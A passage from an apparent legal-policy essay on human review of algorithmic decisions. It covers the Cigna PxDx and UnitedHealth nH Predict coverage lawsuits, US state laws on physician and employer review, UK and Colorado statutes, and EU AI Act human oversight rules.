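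Van Terheyden then used his right to an external review. In late June, seven months after the test, a doctor working for MCMC, an independent review company, read his medical record and found the test necessary and appropriate. The reviewer had the same records as Brenner but did not work for Cigna, which eventually paid for the test.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If that was right, 19 of every 20 refused claims never reached a doctor who looked at the patient's file. Van Terheyden was a physician, so he was better able than most people to judge that the refusal was wrong.

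### A doctor who pushes the button

Several patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because medical directors used PxDx to refuse claims, so the refusals were theirs. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not interpret its promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". That reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even under the standard of review most lenient to Cigna.

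He reached the same result under section 1367.01(e) because, if the patients' allegations were true, the algorithm rather than a physician denied the requests. He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd took a semantic approach, asking what it means for a doctor to make a determination. But his reading was much stricter than the light-touch view of "solely" that some European authors expect judges to take. The rule's wording helps explain this. It lets only a doctor deny a request, so a court has to ask what the doctor did.

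The judge had to assume at this early stage that the allegations were true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. One of Cigna's medical officers stated that patients always receive a separate letter after a PxDx refusal, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, and the judge ruled that they could not challenge the process. Like the Uber drivers and the people SCHUFA scored, they depended on the company's own records to find out how it had treated them.

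Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar class action in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class of patients, and that written arguments on this request end in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

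### A predicted date of discharge

Cigna's doctors reviewed bills for care that patients had already received, whereas UnitedHealth reviews care while patients are still receiving it. A refusal from UnitedHealth can mean that an elderly person has to leave a nursing home or pay for it herself. The patients in this dispute have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

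naviHealth, a company that a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for these plans. Its software, nH Predict, takes in a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function and compares her with similar people in a database of 6 million, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The output includes her likely medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

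UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the staff who handle a patient's file. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or a therapist, deals with the patient, the family and the nursing home. The coordinator uses nH Predict to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be there, and collects the nursing home's documents for each review. The coordinator can approve a longer stay alone but cannot refuse one. A coordinator who cannot determine that the stay is still necessary refers the case to a medical director, who examines the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each doctor.

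UnitedHealth says its medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, apply Medicare's criteria to each person and do not rely on nH Predict. It says the tool helps families and staff plan ahead, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. The company also points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to contain costs and that the federal agency in charge expects insurers to check whether care is necessary.

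### The 1% target

In 2023, the reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT gave a different account of the coordinators' work. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of their series, *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees were under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly and risked losing their jobs if they did not. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide.

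An overall target does not bind a coordinator in each case, because short stays can offset long ones, but it leaves little room. Suppose a team has 100 patients and the tool predicts 16.6 days for each, or 1,660 days in all. The team may exceed the total by about 17 days. If one patient breaks a hip and needs three more weeks, the team misses its target unless other patients leave earlier than predicted.

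The target discourages the coordinator from using her power to approve care. She can formally grant as many days as she considers necessary, but each day beyond the prediction counts against her, while referring the case to a medical director does not. The Austrian employment service left its advisers' corrections out of its performance figures. naviHealth reportedly went further and measured its staff by how closely patients' actual stays matched the forecast, which penalizes the corrections that make a reviewer useful.

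The medical director may still review each file with care, but the target would influence which files reach him and when. A patient who needs 25 days might come up for refusal on day 17, when nobody would otherwise have questioned her stay. If the doctor approves more days, the coordinator may refer her again a week later. Even an impartial doctor makes mistakes, so each referral adds a risk that he will refuse somebody who needs care. The tool could therefore have increased the number of refusals, as the plaintiffs claim, even if only doctors refuse, as UnitedHealth says.

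The estimate also reached the doctors in at least one case. Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The director may have cited the number without relying on it, and one file from another insurer cannot show what happened at UnitedHealth. Still, the file casts some doubt on the company's statement that its doctors decide without the tool.

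Two statistics seem to support the plaintiffs, but neither is conclusive. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a Senate investigation found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The insurer introduced the contractor and the tool together, so either could have caused the increase. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are overturned. The Hospitalist reports that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong. It is still a high reversal rate for decisions that a doctor has supposedly reviewed one by one.

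### Pay and evaluations as evidence

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and others joined them. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, because the Medicare Act displaces state law on how insurers make coverage decisions. Two contract claims survived. To decide them, the court only has to compare the company's conduct with its written promise that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions.

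This narrows what the patients can win. The court will not examine whether it was reasonable to refuse care or to use nH Predict. The policies mention "Clinical Services Staff" as well as physicians, so UnitedHealth could argue that a coordinator's involvement in a decision also satisfies the promise.

UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in denying coverage. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected that limit on 9 March 2026 and ordered the company to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who work on these cases. She also ordered it to disclose how it expected to benefit from nH Predict, whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code or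 the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members.

Elkins treated a doctor's working conditions as evidence of whether the doctor made the decision. The Austrian court had come close to the opposite view in 2020, when it declined to examine whether advisers had enough time. Elkins's order concerns only which documents the plaintiffs may see, and those documents could support UnitedHealth.

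No court has yet ruled on what nH Predict did. Under the *Scheduling Order* (2026) issued on 21 May by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the case was expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth later asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices a regulator has approved. The patients objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year late. At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins allowed the amendment and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to a later *Scheduling Order* (2026). She also asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the trial date may change.

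### What the newer state laws add

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120) passed in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025. It builds on section 1367.01 and bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. PxDx is certainly a software tool, so whether it is also an algorithm is largely irrelevant.

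California's rule used to specify only who must make the decision. The act also requires the doctor to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Signing a batch of 50 refusals without opening a file would plainly violate this requirement, and a court would no longer need to work out what it means to make a determination. The tool may not base its output solely on data about a group of people, and insurers must review its performance periodically and let the state inspect it.

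Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. The word "solely" could raise the same difficulty here as in Article 22 of the GDPR. Texas's Senate Bill 815 is stricter and bars an automated system from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but it is unclear whether software that only picks the cases for review is making part of the decision. Maryland, where van Terheyden lives, adopted a law close to California's.

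The laws have two large gaps. They probably will not help Medicare patients like those suing UnitedHealth, because Tunheim held that the Medicare Act displaces state rules on how insurers decide. Medicare's own rules require insurers to consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, but Tunheim let only the patients' contract claims proceed. State insurance law also mostly does not apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer as administrator. Drozd found, however, that section 1367.01(e) applies to insured employer plans, because it regulates insurance.

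He acknowledged that the rule has drawbacks. Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a health professional decide medical necessity. A doctor's review of a $350 test can cost as much as the claim, so an insurer may go back to paying such claims without examining them. It could also refuse them for reasons that do not require a doctor's involvement, such as a policy exclusion or a wrong code.

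None of these acts sets a minimum time per case or expressly deals with performance targets. A medical director in California with two minutes per file could open the record, read the recommendation and sign, and on paper she would have complied with the act. An insurer could still rank her by how rarely she departs from a predicted discharge date. State inspectors who want to know whether she made the decision herself would have to ask for the kinds of documents Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce, above all the evaluations and pay rules.

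## Statutes that define human involvement

California's physician law specifies the profession of the person who may refuse a claim. Most decisions about people, such as dismissing a warehouse worker, are not reserved for any profession, so lawmakers who want a human to take part in them have to describe what that person must know and do.

Four recent legal texts try to define human involvement. The relevant part of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has been in force since 5 February 2026. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 apply from 1 January 2027. California's SB 947, a law on discipline and dismissal, applies from 1 July 2027.

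One round of dismissals shows how the statutes differ. Suppose a parcel company employs 1,200 people in its warehouses. Its software scores them on speed, errors and attendance, ranks them and proposes dismissing the lowest 60. A manager sees each name with a score and a one-line reason, such as "below target on 14 of 20 shifts". She has been trained on the software and may strike out any name, but she approves all 60 dismissals in an hour.

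### Threshold and duty

A threshold determines whether a law covers a decision, as the word "solely" does in Article 22 of the GDPR. A duty determines what an organisation must do once the law applies. For example, California's physician law requires the doctor to consider the patient's clinical history.

If a law covers only decisions made without a human, a company can avoid it by adding one, and a nominal one is enough unless somebody checks. If the law instead imposes a duty of human involvement, adding a nominal human does not help, because the company must still show that the person did the prescribed work. Legislatures cannot rely on duties alone, because a law without any threshold would cover even ordinary spreadsheets, but they can choose what the threshold measures. The California regulations and the UK act measure the human's contribution, while Colorado's act and SB 947 measure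 the software's.

### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business does the latter if it uses the software's output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement in turn requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

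- She must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision".
- She must "review and analyze" the output and "any other information that is relevant" to the decision.
- She must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the software falls outside the definition, and the business has none of the duties that the regulations impose for automated decisions.

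The parcel company's manager can read the score and may strike out names, but she looked only at the software's output, since the software also supplied the one-line reason. She therefore fails the condition on information, and the company has made 60 dismissals without human involvement.

The regulations do not forbid this. They require the company to tell workers beforehand how the software affects dismissals, and to let them opt out of its use. Under certain conditions an employer can skip the opt-out for hiring or allocating work. That exception does not cover dismissal, but the company can still avoid offering an opt-out if it lets workers appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision and must consider whatever the worker submits. It could thus keep the manager's one-hour routine and carefully review only the cases of workers who appeal. Cigna expected 5% of its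 patients to appeal a refusal, and at that rate three of the 60 workers would get a proper review.

It is unclear how much "any other information that is relevant" requires. The company could add each worker's attendance record to the screen, and the manager could glance at it. The regulations set no minimum time, so only the word "analyze" separates a glance from a review. They also leave open whether she must look for information she hasn't been given, such as a sick note that explains the missed targets.

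A company also makes the first judgment on whether its own manager meets the conditions. If it decides that she does, it sends no notice, and the workers may never learn that software ranked them. The regulations require a business to describe the role of a human whose involvement falls short of the definition, but only a business that admits the shortfall will send that description.

Lawyers are already pointing companies to this route. An article in the National Law Review describes a "human involvement" exception that spares companies "burdensome compliance activities". It adds that reviewers need training and must actively review both the output and other relevant information, so a company that followed the advice in full would give its workers a real review. But until an inspector or a court examines what a manager did, the company benefits from the exception whether her review was diligent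 or nominal.

### "Meaningful" in the UK act

The UK act amended the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the country kept after leaving the EU. The part of the amended 2018 act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which covers law enforcement, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22A of the UK GDPR applies the same test to companies and most public bodies. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling determined the decision.

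Parliament has thus put into statute the rule that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, which the EU left to guidelines. It did not define "meaningful", but the data protection regulator explains the term. That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026.

The ICO's latest consultation draft of its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is dated 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to issue the final guidance in the summer, and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. On 9 November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

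According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, the regulator expects human involvement to be active and genuine. A human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. The manager meets the requirements on timing and authority, but it is much harder to call her hour of involvement active and genuine, and everything she saw came from profiling. The 60 dismissals are therefore probably solely automated.

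The test applies to each decision separately. One minute of review may be enough before dismissing a worker who has not turned up for a month, but far too little for one who missed her targets after changing jobs within the warehouse. A tribunal could therefore find that the manager was meaningfully involved in five of the 60 dismissals but not in the other 55.

The consequences are milder than in the EU. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). If the company has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, it may let software dismiss people, but it must inform them about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which matters if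 the attendance score includes sick leave.

This change gives British employers less reason to involve a human in name only, because doing so now spares them four safeguards instead of a general prohibition. It also removes much of the pressure to involve one meaningfully. The regulator has reason to worry about that, because it spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often rely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO (2026) also notes, in a draft assessment of its guidance, that organisations have been inconsistent in implementing meaningful human involvement.

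### Colorado's test of influence

The Colorado General Assembly replaced its 2024 AI law before that law applied. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, loans, housing or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental and clerical uses do not count. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the previous law also covered output that was merely capable of altering the outcome.

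The manager's hour of work, however diligent, does not change whether this threshold is met, because the software had already affected the outcome by choosing 60 of the 1,200 people. The same wording would probably cover the employer in the earlier example, whose software ranks 500 applications and whose recruiter reads only 20.

ZwillGen nevertheless suggests that if a reviewer checks every output against the inputs and applies her own judgment, a company might argue that the software did not materially influence the result. The argument is more plausible for a single credit score than for a ranking, because even if the manager studied all 60 files for a week, she could not tell whether somebody outside the list had performed worse.

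Since the company is covered, it must post a notice that it uses such software. If it dismisses a worker, it must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The worker can ask how to correct wrong data and can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act describes this reviewer more fully than the other three texts do. She must be trained for the review and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and know the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. She also must not "default to the system output". This condition is unusual because it concerns how she reaches her view, while most legal tests cover only her powers and information.

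By this standard the manager performed no meaningful review, since she saw no shift records and approved every name. But Colorado requires review only after a dismissal and only on request, so the hour she spent approving the names broke no rule. The company complies if a better reviewer is available to dismissed workers who ask.

The act does not define "commercially reasonable", so it is uncertain how many files the employer must review. At an hour per file, one person could review all 60 in about a week and a half, which an employer of 1,200 people could hardly call excessive. A shop with eight employees might have nobody qualified except the owner who made the decision. It will also be difficult to prove in any single case that a reviewer defaulted to the software. The evidence would have to come from patterns, such as a reviewer upholding 200 dismissals in a row, which is ambiguous in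 the same way as a low override rate.

The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027 and may define "materially influence" more closely, with presumptions and examples. Only he can enforce the act, and workers cannot sue under it. If a company can still correct a violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so. For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed that the work would take four-tenths of a full-time post. With that budget, most dismissed workers will probably depend on their employer's willingness to comply.

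### SB 947 and corroboration

SB 947, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is the only one of the four that specifies what a person must do before a dismissal. An employer may not "rely solely on an ADS", or automated decision system, to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as evaluations, personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

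In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" describes the processing, while in SB 947 it describes what the employer relied on. A manager who reads only the score is relying solely on the software, whatever authority she has. On this reading, the parcel company broke the flat ban 60 times.

The company would answer that her own judgment was a second basis for the decision. This would not help much, because the company still relied primarily on the ranking and she corroborated nothing. The dismissals look unlawful on either view, but not under the other three texts.

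What counts as corroboration is less clear. If the company argues that the manager reviewed the data behind the score by reading "below target on 14 of 20 shifts," a court should reject this, since the software's own output cannot corroborate its score. If she had opened the shift records, she would apparently have done enough, because the statute lets her use the data that produced the output. But if the worker's scanner was faulty on those 14 shifts, the records and the score would agree and both would be wrong.

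A stricter version of the bill would have dealt with this. In June 2026 the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text dropped those words. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, tells its clients that a manager will need to go through evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That is sound advice, but the statute lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

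Employers who dismiss someone mainly on the basis of software must also give her a separate written notice confirming that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The parcel company would have to send 60 of these notices, all of them false. Signing a false statement is a bigger step than skipping a review, so the requirement may deter some employers, though it adds little work for honest ones.

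If a case reaches the Labor Commissioner or a court and someone shows that the employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in the Uber case by interpretation. The clause in California's law that shifts the burden of proof refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law concerns discipline and termination. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift for dismissals, although a court would probably treat the wording as a leftover from an earlier version.

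The penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counts as one violation, the parcel company risks $30,000. Paying a manager $50 an hour to spend an hour on each file would cost $3,000. A company that considered only these two sums would do the reviews if it thought the chance of getting caught was more than one in ten. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which gives the company more reason to do the reviews.

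### A manager who takes her time

Suppose instead that the manager spends a week and a half on the list. She reads the shift records and personnel files, talks to the supervisors and strikes out 12 names. The other 48 workers lose their jobs after a careful review.

Under California's privacy regulations, the company now has human involvement and the rules no longer apply, so the 48 have no right under them to a notice, an opt-out, an appeal or an explanation of the software. In Britain they also lose the safeguards for automated decisions, though they keep their general data protection rights. In Colorado the ranking probably still materially influenced the outcome, so they can ask for an explanation and a second review. Under SB 947 the company has met its duty to corroborate. If the ranking was still its main reason for the dismissals, it must still send the notice and, on request, describe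 the data it used.

There is a fair argument for the first two results. The rights exist to make up for a missing human, and a company that must provide both a careful review and a full appeal may decide to save money on the review. But workers cannot judge whether a review was careful if nobody tells them that software ranked them. Lawmakers could keep a threshold for the expensive duties, such as the appeal, and require notice whether or not the threshold is met. Colorado comes closest to this arrangement.

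In California, SB 947 and the privacy regulations will both apply from July 2027, because SB 947 leaves the regulations in place for the businesses they cover. An employer that corroborates a dismissal with personnel files and interviews will usually also meet the regulations' definition of human involvement. One that checks only the data behind the score may satisfy SB 947 but not the regulations, which require the reviewer to consider any other relevant information.

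### Objections from employers and unions

California's regulator, the CPPA, first proposed a much wider threshold. Its March 2024 draft also covered software whose output a human used "as a key factor" in a decision, which would have included the careful manager (CPPA, 2024). Businesses objected. One commenter, in a collection published by the CPPA, argued that the privacy statute does not permit the agency to regulate human decisions merely because technology informs them, and noted that people have relied on technology in this way for decades, for example in medical diagnostics. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that a later draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions (CalChamber, 2025). The final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

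The objection to regulating human decisions has some force as an argument about the agency's powers, since the statute mentions only "automated" decision-making, but it is weaker as an argument about risk. A worker can lose her job when a hurried manager follows a score as surely as when the score takes effect by itself. The manager's decision can be shown to fall under the final definition only if someone looks into how the manager worked.

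Employers' main complaint about SB 947 is the time that compliance would take. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* warns that human involvement and corroborating evidence may limit the efficiency that companies gain from the software. Reviewing the 60 names would take perhaps 60 hours, but the company would still save the time needed to compare 1,200 workers. The objection therefore matters mostly to employers that discipline many people for small infractions.

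Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) reports that he considered its requirement to notify workers before using such software too burdensome. The 2026 bill, SB 947, requires notice only afterwards, so a worker learns about the software when she loses her job. The privacy regulations require advance notice from employers whose reviewers do not meet the regulations' standards.

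Organised labour got less than it wanted. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature (2026), and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as the country's first law of its kind in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves and their right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. Workers can now request only a description of that data. The legislature also replaced "worker" with "employee" and took deactivation out of the main provisions, so it is doubtful that the law would help drivers like those who sued Uber.

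The right to sue was probably the most valuable of these. A worker with a lawyer can demand the manager's log-in times and use them to show that the manager spent a minute on each name. The Labor Commissioner can do the same, but has to choose among complaints from the whole state. A collective agreement can also waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management, which gives unions something to bargain with.

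### The federal challenge to Colorado's law

The federal government first objected to Colorado's earlier law, Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out this law, suggesting it might force AI models to produce false results, and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By the time Colorado passed the replacement in May 2026, federal courts were reviewing the constitutional limits of state AI regulation, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026).

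The new act is less open to this objection. It contains no separate duty to prevent discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws, which apply whether or not an employer uses software. Holland & Knight (2026) also considers "materially influence" more precise than the old standard. The act's remaining requirements are mostly for notices, records, corrections and human review.

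A challenger could still argue that compulsory notices infringe companies' freedom of speech, or that one state should not set the terms for software sold across the country. Neither argument has much to do with human review of a dismissal, but in practice the review depends on the notices. If a court struck down only the notices, a dismissed warehouse worker in Colorado would still have the right to request a human review but might never learn that she had a reason to.

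## The EU AI Act and the person assigned to oversee

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk mainly by the use its provider, the company supplying it, intends. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so a tool that ranks job applicants normally falls under the strict rules even if a recruiter reads every application herself. Similarly, a manager in Colorado cannot take a ranking outside the state's new act by studying the ranking more carefully, because coverage depends on what the software contributed.

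Two of these rules concern the person who oversees the system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to assign someone to do this. The EU postponed both articles in July 2026, so neither applies yet. Hiring tools must comply from 2 December 2027.

### What the provider must build in

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the current wording of the first rule. Providers must design a high-risk system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A company that trained its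 hiring tool on poor data is therefore not supposed to rely on an alert recruiter to make up for it.

Under the Act, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a hiring tool might hold back every rejection until a recruiter releases it, or the provider might specify that the employer should read a sample of rejected applications every week. The weekly sample is easier to neglect than the built-in hold, especially in a busy month.

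Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a tool to rank job applicants. The overseer must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, such as a week in which nobody over 50 reaches the shortlist. She must be able to remain aware of automation bias. She must be able to interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability or a position among the applicants. In any particular case, she must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the tool at all. Finally, she must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

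The stop button makes more sense for a machine than for software that produces a ranking. When someone stops a hiring tool, the safe state is presumably one in which applications wait for a person and do not count as rejected.

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for the overseer to override a score. The provider does not breach the article merely because the overseer never does so, but Article 14 does cover design faults, such as an override function hidden so deep in the menus that overseers rarely intervene. Colorado's act, by comparison, forbids its reviewer to default to the software's output.

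### Two people for one face

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 14 does not prescribe a number of reviewers for any other use.

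Suppose a stadium may lawfully compare visitors with a list of banned fans, and a steward working alone would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. Two stewards judging independently would both confirm one false match in a hundred. If the second simply trusted the first, the rate would stay at one in ten. The real rate would probably lie somewhere between, since both stewards look at the same blurred picture. The requirement that they judge separately therefore protects the visitor more than the requirement that there be two of them. Uber also required two employees to agree before it closed a driver's account, but it could not show the Amsterdam Court of Appeal what either of them had looked at.

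The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A border post with one officer on the night shift could hardly follow it. But in these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained or refused entry to a country.

Under paragraph 10 of the second rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the police still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on software that identifies people from recorded material. The paragraph uses the GDPR's word "solely", so it leaves open how much an officer must do before a decision no longer rests on the match alone.

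### Whom the deployer must choose

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Working Party's formula for the GDPR mentions only authority and competence. Training and support must come from the employer, so if a recruiter misreads scores because nobody explained them to her, her mistake is evidence against her employer.

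The Act does not define "necessary", and its list does not mention time, although a recruiter with ten minutes a week for the task plainly lacks support. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a piece in the legal newsletter In Principle, also finds the Act unclear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI. Paragraph 3 lets the deployer organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, so it can choose a recruiter, a compliance officer or a team. The article does not cover the overseer's performance targets, which may have mattered more than formal powers in the case of the American insurer's care coordinators.

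Many companies seem to have done little so far. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves compliance with Article 26(2). A chart shows that somebody holds the post, but to show that this person has authority, the employer would need something like a written power to suspend the tool, and preferably a record of that person using it.

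The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. The overseer is most likely to notice such a problem first, so an employer that gives her no way to reach whoever can switch off the tool may fail in its duty to suspend it.

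Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws specify too little about the quality of the people involved. She wants organisations to set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character, and to include reviewer requirements and performance reviews in their impact assessments. The performance review is the more useful proposal, because an employer can check how many faulty rankings a recruiter corrected. Moral character is much harder to assess, and a manager could use the criterion to remove an overseer who objects too often.

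The EU has meanwhile relaxed the more general duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article, and they now need only take measures to support this understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. Article 26(2) still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

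### No exit through a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions, does not apply if a human really makes the decision. The AI Act has no such exclusion. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that oversight changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in the listed areas, but not those that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their suitability would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

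The Act also does not generally require the overseer to decide each case. She can watch the rankings as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. Because the AI Act does not change the GDPR, an employer has to comply with both, and can easily satisfy one while breaking the other.

For example, the employer whose software ranks 500 applications and passes on 20 could appoint a well-trained overseer who checks samples of the other 480 and can stop the tool. That might be adequate oversight under the AI Act, but the rejections may still be solely automated under the GDPR because no person decided on most of them. If a recruiter instead reads all 500 applications and makes up her own mind, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, but the AI Act still requires the employer to train her, keep the logs and monitor the tool.

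Article 26(11) also requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A job applicant must therefore be told about the software even if a recruiter considered her file carefully, in which case the GDPR's special duties to inform her about automated decisions would not apply. The notice does not entitle her to have the overseer look at her case.

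### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference between the two laws by the human's causal role. They call a person in the loop "constitutive" and compare her to a gate, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without her. They call a person on the loop "corrective" and compare her to a switch, because the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. If software drafts rejections and sends none until a recruiter approves them, she is a gate, however routine her approval. If it sends them after 24 hours unless she objects, she is a switch. Baum and Laux see the step from approval to veto as a change in kind, while older scales of automation treat it as one more degree of machine authority.

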